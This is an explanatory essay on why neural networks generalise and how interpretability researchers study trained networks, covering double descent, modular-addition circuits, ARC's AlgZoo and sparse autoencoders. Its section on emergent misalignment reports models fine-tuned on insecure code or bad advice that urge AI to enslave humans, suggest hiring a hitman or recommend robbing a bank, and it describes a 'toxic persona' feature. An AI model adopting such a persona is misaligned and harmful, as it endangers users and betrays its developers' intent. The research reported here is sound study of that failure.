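One traditional explanation for a model's good results on new data is that it can represent only fairly simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this can't be the reason here, because a network limited to simple rules would have failed to fit the random labels. Engineers also often add a penalty for complexity during training, called regularisation, but Zhang and colleagues found that networks could do well without it. So the same architecture and training procedure produced a good classifier when the labels were real, but only memorised the training data when they were random.

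A related surprise is called double descent. As researchers make a model larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the model starts to fit noise, and then falls again. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows this for image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains that the error peaks when the model can only just fit all its training examples.

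Fitting a curve to ten points shows why. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through all ten points, and it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand coefficients, infinitely many polynomials pass through the points, and some of them are smooth. Whether the larger polynomial does better depends on which of these curves the fitting procedure produces.

The same reasoning explains how extra data can do harm. A model with 100 weights has plenty of freedom in how it fits 50 examples, but almost none in how it fits 100. Going from 50 examples to 100 can therefore make the model worse, before many more examples make it better again.

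### Wilson's answer

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that these results should not have puzzled anyone for long. Reports of double descent date back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. Double descent also occurs in ordinary linear models, which can likewise fit pure noise and yet do well on data with a real pattern.

Wilson explains both with what he calls a soft inductive bias. A modeller who is worried about overfitting can forbid complicated solutions, for instance by allowing only straight lines. Or the modeller can allow everything and prefer simple solutions. Wilson's example is a polynomial with a great many terms, fitted by minimising:

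loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, and γ is a number greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on an equally large constant term. When the points lie on a straight line, the solution with the smallest penalty is a straight line, even though the polynomial could bend a hundred times. If the points are pure noise and the modeller requires a close fit, the polynomial will use the heavily penalised terms to pass through every point.

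Neural networks have no such explicit penalty on each power of x, but Wilson thinks that their size and training give them a similar preference. He supports this with a mathematical guarantee of a kind that statisticians have known for decades:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

R(h) is the average error of a network h on new examples, and R̂(h) is its average error on the n training examples. Δ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 if each answer is either right or wrong. P(h) is a weight that someone assigns to the network before seeing the data, and the weights of all possible networks must add up to at most 1. δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

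A good choice of P(h) assigns higher probability to networks that can be compressed into a small computer file. If the compressed file has C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The error on new examples is then at most the training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the size of the compressed file and shrinks as the number of training examples rises, and its formula doesn't include the number of weights.

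Suppose a network gets 2% of its 50,000 training photographs wrong and can be compressed to 2,000 bits. With a δ of 5%, the penalty is about 0.12, so the network's error on new photographs is at most about 14%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be nearly so small, because a random list of that length with ten possible labels takes about 166,000 bits to write down. The penalty is then about 1.07, which guarantees nothing, since no error rate can exceed 1. This is as it should be, because the network can only guess the labels of new photographs.

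The figure of two thousand bits is invented, and a file that size is very small. But Sanae Lotfi and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for a real network with millions of weights and showed, with at least 95% confidence, that its error on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6%. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure of generalisation should distinguish natural data from random data. Wilson replies that the measure used in this calculation does so and has always been able to.

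Double descent has a similar explanation. Once a network has more weights than it needs to fit the data, many settings of the weights fit equally well. Wilson argues that the simpler ones take up far more of the available space, so training is likely to find one of them. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low loss. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the ordinary way, so gradient descent can't be the whole reason for the preference for simpler settings.

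### What the guarantee leaves out

If Wilson is right, Guest and colleagues have a good example of people mistaking their own unfamiliarity with a theory for something mysterious about the network. Some people have replied by questioning how much the theory covers. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent depends on measuring complexity by the number of weights, and that nobody should expect it when engineers stop training early. Double descent generally doesn't show up in scaling studies of language models. The paper also says that research on the effect led to useful methods and a healthy rethink of old assumptions.

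Researchers also haven't settled on how to measure or explain generalisation. *Position* (2025) has the subtitle "Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) takes its title from universal induction, an idealised way of learning that considers every possible program and favours shorter ones. Wilson also uses universal induction as one way to choose P(h).

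A more serious limit is that people can calculate the guarantee only after training, when they have a network to compress. The guarantee shows that a compressible network with a low training error will do well on new data, but it does not explain why training produced a compressible network. Larger networks often compress to smaller files than small networks do, and Wilson calls the reason "a fascinating open question".

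The guarantee also applies only to new examples from the same source as the old ones. Suppose every dog in a collection of photographs stands on grass, and a network identifies dogs by detecting grass. It might compress well and be very accurate on new photographs from the collection, and the guarantee would hold. But the network would still fail on a dog in a kitchen, and the size of its file wouldn't show that it relies on grass.

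Wilson's paper ends with a list of things that set neural networks apart. One is that they learn which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle have little in common pixel by pixel, but a network that predicts the angle can learn to represent them as alike. Wilson says it isn't entirely clear why networks learn such representations so efficiently. Another item is mode connectivity. If engineers train the same network twice from different random weights, they can often find a path between the two trained sets of weights along which the training loss stays close to zero. Yet the networks along the path make different predictions on new examples. Wilson explains why a network that fits the data can still predict well, but that doesn't explain which of the possible networks the engineers have.

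### Bad code and bad advice

The third surprise came from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on extra data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The researchers expected the model to learn to write insecure code, and it did so on more than 80% of new coding requests.

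But the model also changed in ways unrelated to code. It wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. When a user said they'd had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, which the researchers define as malicious or harmful in ways the developers didn't intend, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

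They tried several variations to find out what mattered:

- They fine-tuned the model in much the same way on secure code.
- They fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them.
- They kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for security flaws, for example to use in a class.

None of these produced similar behaviour. The last is the most informative because it kept the code the same and changed only the apparent reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues inferred that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the answers, since a programmer who secretly adds flaws to a stranger's software means harm, while one who writes them for a lesson is helping.

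The effect also appeared without training on code. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, and it produced many with bad associations, such as 666. They removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training data. Numbers from a model without the evil instruction had practically no such effect.

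Betley and colleagues also tested whether the effect came from the later training that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant. They fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that hadn't had that training. It also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't require the later training.

An AI model graded the answers in these experiments, and the researchers caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. But the difference between 20% and 0% is too large for overly strict grading to explain, and other groups have found the effect in many models.

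### A villain among the features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that fine-tuning on many kinds of bad advice has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ways to make money quickly. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

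They then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers treat these components as candidate features. There were 2.1 million of them, and the search went as follows:

1. Give both versions of the model the same 44 questions and record how active each component is on average.
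2. Pick the 1,000 or so components that became more active after fine-tuning.
3. Add each of these to the original model's activations and see whether its answers become misaligned.
4. Keep the ten with the strongest effect that still leave the answers coherent, and look at the texts that activate them most.

One of the ten stood out, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models made such answers much rarer. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and in some cases its activity revealed the misalignment before a test of the model's answers did.

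So the extra training seems to have strengthened the model's existing representation of a certain kind of nasty character, which affected its answers on subjects other than code. Wang and colleagues found further support in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They rewarded it for wrong answers, so it received only a single number per answer and had no examples to imitate. It still became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". Training on about 200 examples of good behaviour was enough to stop a model trained on insecure code from giving misaligned answers.

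Several groups followed this up in 2026. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the worry that the feature might only describe models that had already gone wrong. It extracts persona directions from a model before anyone had fine-tuned a misaligned version, and compares their effect with that of random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models whose weights anyone can download. Turning up single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

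This explanation is fairly satisfying. People wrote stories about villains, the model learned to represent villains in order to predict the stories, and fine-tuning on sabotaged code made that representation more active. It also agrees with what Guest and colleagues say about data, since the model learned about villains from human writing. But their account of networks as stores of data wouldn't have led anyone to predict that fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of insecure code would make the model act like a villain in a conversation about marriage.

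The account is still incomplete. According to Nature Asia, how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to others "remains unclear", and Betley and colleagues call the cause an important open question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment affected some questions much more than others. A model's activations before fine-tuning helped predict which questions would be affected, but did not explain why. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another process, in which a model becomes worse at keeping characters apart, and proposes an experiment to test whether a model can shift towards harmful characters without this happening.

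People and an AI model chose the name "toxic persona" after reading the texts that activated the feature most, so even the name is an interpretation. Whatever the feature should be called, the steering experiments show that it affects the answers, but they don't show how it leads from a question about a husband to a sentence about a hitman.

### What a surprise measures

Someone who had read Opper's work from 1989 had no reason to be surprised by double descent thirty years later. Anyone who had worked out p¹⁰ would have expected scores on long sums to rise sharply. People are surprised when results differ from what they expected, and they can correct those expectations by learning about statistics or test scores, without learning anything about a particular network.

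Wang and colleagues make a similar point about emergent misalignment. They think it surprised people because the words for the training, "producing insecure code", are so unlike the words for the result, "being generally evil". Those are human descriptions, and the model's internal features evidently didn't separate the two behaviours in the same way.

This supports Guest and colleagues against anyone who treats every surprise as proof of a mystery. But it doesn't help them show that the builders understood these networks all along, because people had to look inside the networks to explain the sudden jump in copying and the villain. Those people still didn't understand the whole network. The ten features that Wang and colleagues selected are about one in every 210,000 that their method produced, and someone who fully understood all ten would still not know how GPT-4o adds two numbers.

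## Whether knowing the parts reveals the learned algorithm

A person can write an algorithm into a transformer's weights without training it. That person knows how the network works before it processes any input, even though it has the same kinds of parts as a trained network. Comparing the handwritten network with a trained one shows how much of that knowledge comes from knowing the parts.

### Weights that a person specified

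*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer instead of instructions for a processor. People write the programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. Some operations change the value at each token separately, as a layer of ordinary units can. Others gather information from several tokens, as attention does.

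One of the programs sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For each number, it counts how many others in the list are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list. In the list 30, 10, 20, no number is smaller than 10, one is smaller than 20, and two are smaller than 30, so the sorted order is 10, 20, 30. In the compiled network, one attention layer and the layer of units after it do the counting, and a second attention layer moves the numbers to their places.

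Another program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter x. For each token, its network keeps 14 numbers whose purposes are all known. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the token is an x, and one holds the fraction.

Guest and colleagues' argument holds for these networks, since their makers know the purpose, the parts and the procedure. But they know the procedure because they wrote the RASP program. A stranger who received only the file of weights would have to work it out, as people do with a trained network. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing interpretability methods on compiled networks, where researchers can check whether a method recovers the known program. With a trained network, they usually have no answer to check against.

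Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, because Tracr reserves a separate space for every variable. Lindner and colleagues therefore also made messier networks, using gradient descent to squeeze a compiled network's variables into fewer dimensions while requiring it to carry out the same computation. This compression dropped unneeded features and stored less important ones in superposition, with several features sharing the same space. In these networks, training determined how the weights encoded an algorithm that a person had chosen.

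### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a trained network whose algorithm nobody had specified. The network did modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. The network's task used 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 plus 50 was 37.

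A programmer would do this in one line, by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Nanda and colleagues instead trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. They kept training, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

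The architecture, data and objective were the same after 1,000 passes as after 20,000. To tell whether the network was using stored answers or a general method, someone who knew all three would also have needed to know how long it had trained and what usually happens in such training.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network, they found that it used trigonometry, in roughly these steps:

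1. Place each number n on a circle at an angle wn, and represent it by the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. Combine the cosines and sines of a and b to get the cosine and sine of w(a+b).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
4. Repeat this for several values of w, and add up the scores.

The second step uses two identities that students learn at school:

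cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On an ordinary clock, for example, the numbers are 30° apart, so 9 is at 270°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The number 5 is at 150°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

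With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only about 3° apart, and an answer wrong by one would score 0.998. The network avoided such near-ties by using five circles. In each, w is 2πk/113, where k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle. The five values of k were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores of four possible answers to 100 plus 50, assuming that all five circles count equally, which is only approximately true in the real network.

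| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The first circle hardly distinguishes 45 from the right answer, 37, but the second rules out 45. The answer 53 scores well on three circles and badly on the other two. It ties with 21 for the highest total score among the wrong answers, and the right answer scores much higher than both.

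### How they checked

People are good at seeing patterns in numbers, so an elegant account like this one needs testing. Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the weights. The weights that represent the input numbers could have contained 56 frequencies, one for each value of k. Only six were significantly present, and later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 behaved mostly like a combination of waves of a single frequency.

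Then they removed frequencies from the output scores. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing any of the others did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the calculation had apparently been making the network's predictions worse.

They did something similar with the activations of the middle layer. By their account, only ten patterns in these activations mattered, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

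This is strong evidence, because a mistaken account would be unlikely to show so precisely which parts the network can do without. But according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues described what the middle layer produces but not how its units produce it, so that layer was still a black box.

The account also explained the timing of the jump. At each point in training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric method gradually formed, but test results barely changed. The jump came only in the last stage, when the network lost its memorised answers. The training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and the trigonometric method needed smaller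 weights than memorising did. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never made the jump.

Nanda and colleagues still could not predict when the jump would come. They also did much of the analysis by hand, and their measures work only for small networks on this one task.

### From random numbers to an algorithm

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) went much further in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using even simpler networks with two layers and no attention. They studied these mostly on a "clock" with 23 numbers. Each of the 512 units ended up with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. A single unit gives a noisy answer, but units that share a frequency have their waves shifted by different amounts, spread evenly around the circle, so their errors largely cancel out, much as in a majority vote.

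He and colleagues also explain how a unit gets its frequency. Its random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, a frequency grows faster if it starts out larger and if the unit's input and output weights are already better aligned for it. The fastest one soon dominates, and the others remain negligible.

This comes close to what Guest and colleagues' view requires, because it derives the learned mechanism from how people built and trained the network. Someone who knows the architecture, the task and the random starting weights can work out which frequency a unit will probably learn. But researchers could do the derivation only because they had already looked inside trained networks and found the waves, so they knew what to derive. The derivation took pages of proofs for a network that adds two numbers below 23, and much of the theory assumes units that square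 their inputs, which are easier to analyse than the units in the main experiments.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that a similar network trained on the same task need not learn the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found. They trained transformers on modular addition with 59 numbers, one with ordinary attention and the other with attention fixed so that both input numbers always counted equally.

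They concluded that the first network used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which they named the Clock. The Clock multiplies cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. The second network lacked this way of multiplying and used another method, which they named the Pizza. The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs.

This works because, on a 12-hour clock face, all pairs of numbers with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies on the line from the centre to 2. On a clock, 12 and 4 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies on the same line. So does the midpoint of 6 and 10, but on the other side of the centre, towards 8. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is nearest. The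 lines divide the face into slices, which give the algorithm its name.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The scores of the two methods differ accordingly:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

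Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

When a and b are almost opposite, the extra factor in the Pizza is close to zero, so all the answers get nearly the same score. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. For each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got 33% of the sums right with only one circle and 91% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

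Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the attention between these extremes, along with the width of the networks. The networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Both methods could give perfect accuracy, so a user who saw only the answers would not have noticed the change.

Many networks used neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. In others, the numbers lay along a line or on a complicated three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

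That made inferring the algorithm from the plan look hopeless in general. If one setting could change the method on such a simple task, someone who knew the plan and had fully analysed a similar network might still get the algorithm wrong.

### One scheme after all?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks have more in common than this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of a search program that use the same strategy but store their lists differently in code.

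They relate this strategy to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about splitting a problem in modular arithmetic into smaller ones. For example, someone can add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock by using their remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 0 and 2, which add up to 2. Dividing by 4 leaves 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. The answer is 2, because it is the only number on the clock that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases.

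A prime number such as 59 or 113 can't be split in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar but approximate. Each frequency gives high scores to a group of answers, and only the right answer is in every group. The table of scores for 100 plus 50 shows this on a small scale, since 45 and 53 each score well on some circles but only 37 scores well on all.

Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and they confirmed this in trained networks of several kinds. But they don't know why one-layer networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, while networks with more layers, or with trainable representations of the inputs, use only a few. Nor do they know how many units each frequency needs, although they point out that people have understood the mathematics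 of this task for about 1,500 years.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute the facts. They downloaded the trained networks Zhong and colleagues published, grouped the units by frequency and examined what each group represented. In the supposed Clock network, the first layer of units received the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. They then trained hundreds more networks and found the two types almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

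This disagreement is partly about words. Whether two procedures count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes, and Marr's algorithmic level has no sharp boundary with the implementation level below it. But whether a network's first layer represents midpoints is a question of fact. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, researchers spent nearly three years with a partly mistaken description of one of the field's most thoroughly studied small networks, even though they could read every weight.

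If networks do share a scheme, reasoning from the plan to the algorithm is easier. A vet knows where to find the heart of a cat she has never seen, because other people have dissected cats. Similarly, someone who knew that a network had learned modular addition could make a good guess at its method. But this knowledge comes from examining earlier networks, and modular addition may be an unusually favourable case. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of networks that had learned memory and decision-making tasks. They report that networks that perform equally well on the same task can differ dramatically inside.

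### Four hundred and thirty-two weights

Size may not be the main obstacle to understanding a network, since even one small enough to print on a single page may be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI safe, tested this in January 2026 with *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks ARC studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

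The smallest of these has ten weights and handles lists of two, where the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC understands it well enough to have written a perfect version by hand. That version has two units, A and B, which both start at 0 and change as follows each time the network reads a number x:

new A = max(0, x − A + B)

new B = max(0, A − B − x)

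If the list is 3, 5, then after the first number A is 3 and B is 0. After the second, A is max(0, 5 − 3 + 0) = 2, and B is max(0, 3 − 0 − 5) = 0. In general, the final value of A is the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the final value of B is the amount by which the first exceeds the second. Only one of them can be above zero. Here A is above zero, so the first number is smaller. The trained network does almost the same thing, and its rare mistakes occur when the two numbers are nearly equal.

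The next network in the study has 32 weights and reads lists of three. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this one. The third has 432 weights and 16 units, reads lists of ten, and picks the right place 95.3% of the time. ARC got stuck trying to understand it.

ARC made some progress. One unit roughly tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one. Others track the largest number with a different one left out. These values are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 4 or the 7 still gives 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But that network has 22 units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 units to them. It had a rough account of five units, while most of the other 11 had dense connections that it couldn't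 make sense of.

ARC sets a high standard for explanations. An adequate one must let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, at least as precisely as they could by testing the network on random lists with the same amount of computing. For full understanding, ARC also limits how many separate facts about the weights the explanation can rely on. Their total, counted in bits, should not exceed the amount of selection that training did. The explanation of the ten-weight network uses about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible. By a looser standard, people already understand a fair amount about the larger network, and readers who took up ARC's challenge have since worked out what more of its units do.

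Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing the parts is enough to reveal the learned algorithm. People know exactly what this network is for, can write down its layout in three lines, and can read all its weights in a few minutes. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret", and Kimi K3 has about 6.5 billion times as many weights as this one.

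How briefly a network's method can be described depends on its regularity as well as the network's size. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied has more than 200,000 weights, yet people can describe its method in a few lines of trigonometry because the same kind of wave turns up in hundreds of units. If the 432-weight network relies on a dozen different tricks that compensate for one another's errors, it may have no comparably short description, and Gyges' worry about compact networks would apply even at this size.

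### A circuit that evolved

Engineers had met a similar problem in electronics long before. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported using simulated evolution to configure a field-programmable gate array. This type of chip is a grid of simple cells that people can rewire by loading a new settings file. A program generated many random settings files, loaded each onto the real chip, measured how well it did, and bred new ones from the best.

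The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally use a clock, a steady pulse for timing the signal. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the circuit that emerged after thousands of generations did this without a clock or any parts outside the chip. It occupied an area of only 100 cells. Some of these looked unnecessary, but the circuit worked less well without them. A few had no connection for passing a signal to the rest.

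Thompson knew what every cell was and how the settings connected them, but the wiring diagram wasn't enough to explain how the circuit worked. The reason is different from the one for neural networks. The standard description of a cell as a switch that is either on or off leaves out the voltages in the silicon, which rise and fall gradually and may affect neighbouring cells. Designers normally work hard to make such effects irrelevant, but the evolutionary process didn't exclude them, and the circuit used them.

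A neural network has no such hidden properties. Its file of weights can be run on any computer with the same results, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas Thompson's file of settings might not work on a different chip. Thompson's circuit is a more extreme case than a network, but it shows that an automatic search can find a solution that human designers wouldn't normally produce and may have trouble understanding.

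### A processor that people already understood

Failing to explain a machine doesn't show that it has no explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this with a classic microprocessor that engineers had designed and understood at every level. They applied popular neuroscience methods to it to see whether these would reveal how it processed information.

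As *A dynamical perspective*, a paper on gene regulation in single cells, sums up the study, the techniques couldn't provide a satisfying explanation of how the processor worked. This was even though Jonas and Kording, unlike neuroscientists, could record whatever they liked, do any experiment, and compare the results with how the processor actually worked.

Such methods can mislead. Suppose an experimenter disables one transistor in a computer and one video game stops working while others still run. The experimenter might report finding the transistor for that game. But the transistor may belong to a circuit that adds numbers in a certain way, which only that game needs. The experiment shows that the game depends on the transistor, but gives little evidence of what the transistor does.

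The study should worry interpretability researchers, because they also disable parts of a system and look for patterns in its activity. The processor's designers could have explained how it worked, so the fault lay with the methods. A similar failure on a neural network therefore doesn't show that the network can't be explained. Nobody can supply the explanation for the 432-weight network, so it is harder to tell whether the methods are too weak or the network has no simple explanation.

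### Programs that outgrow their authors

People can also lose track of what they designed themselves. In the 1990s many organisations realised that some of their programs stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had written this code deliberately, but many of them had since left, and the organisations had to pay people to search through it to find out how it handled dates.

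Large programs can surprise their authors even when all of them are still working on the program. Suppose one programmer writes a routine that reads a thermometer and returns −1 if the thermometer is broken. Another programmer, who doesn't know this, averages the readings from a hundred thermometers. Both pieces of code are simple, and each author understands their own. Yet the building's average temperature seems to drop a little whenever a thermometer fails, and it may take days to find out why.

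Compilers also produce instructions that nobody wrote. A compiler may reorder a program's steps, merge some and delete others to make it faster, and few programmers could explain the resulting instructions one by one. Normally they don't have to, because they can read the original code. If a company loses that code and keeps only the instructions, its engineers have to work out from them what the program does, much as interpretability researchers do with a trained network.

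The difference between designed and learned mechanisms is therefore one of degree. Programmers usually make hand-written code easier to understand by naming variables, dividing the work into routines and perhaps leaving comments. A trained network has none of these aids, so people have to investigate it, as kripken argues, much like something in nature. A compressed Tracr network falls in between, since a person wrote its algorithm but training arranged its weights.

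People can also design a mechanism that networks learn in training. McCracken and colleagues mention that Andrey Gromov constructed a solution to modular addition mathematically, with a single wave for each unit. Anyone who sets a network's weights from such formulas has fully designed it, using a method that researchers also found in networks that learned it themselves.

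## What has been explained inside language models

Nobody can write down a language model's weights from a formula, as Gromov did for modular addition, so people who want to know how one works have to start with the finished model. The most common method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations.
2. Train a second network to break those activations down into features.
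3. Pick one request and trace how the active features affect one another and the model's answer.
4. Change some of those features inside the model and check whether the answer changes as expected.

The first step in explaining a language model is easy because engineers can copy every number it computes. But a typical unit is a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so knowing which units are active doesn't do much to explain the model. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which would let a network store more features than it has units.

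### Breaking activations into features

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, turns a list of activations into a much longer list of features and then rebuilds the activations from them. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model:

features: f = g(W₁x)

reconstruction: x̂ = W₂f

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, and g replaces anything below a threshold with zero. The first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second part grows as more features become active, and researchers choose λ to set how much it counts.

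Suppose this part of the model has only two units, with activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features. Each point of feature A adds 1 to the first unit, and each point of B adds 1 to the second. Each point of C adds 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second. Three points of A and four of B rebuild the activations exactly, but so do five points of C. The penalty favours the solution with C because it uses only one feature.

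Researchers then read the texts that activate feature C most. If these are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers name the feature after it. The loss rewards only accuracy and sparseness, so a feature may have no sensible name.

A sparse autoencoder can show what a model represents at a given point, but not how the model produced that representation. To study this, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts the output of a layer of units from the layer's input. The transcoder's features can then replace the layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one.

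The researchers' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%. They also replaced the ordinary layers of a smaller model with transcoder features and had the result predict text. On a test that left out the easiest words, it predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

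### Tracing one answer

A copy that agrees with the original half the time isn't good enough for studying a particular answer. For each request, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add correction terms for whatever the features miss, and they fix the attention at the values it had in the original model. The copy then gives exactly the same output for that request, and one feature affects a later one in a simple way:

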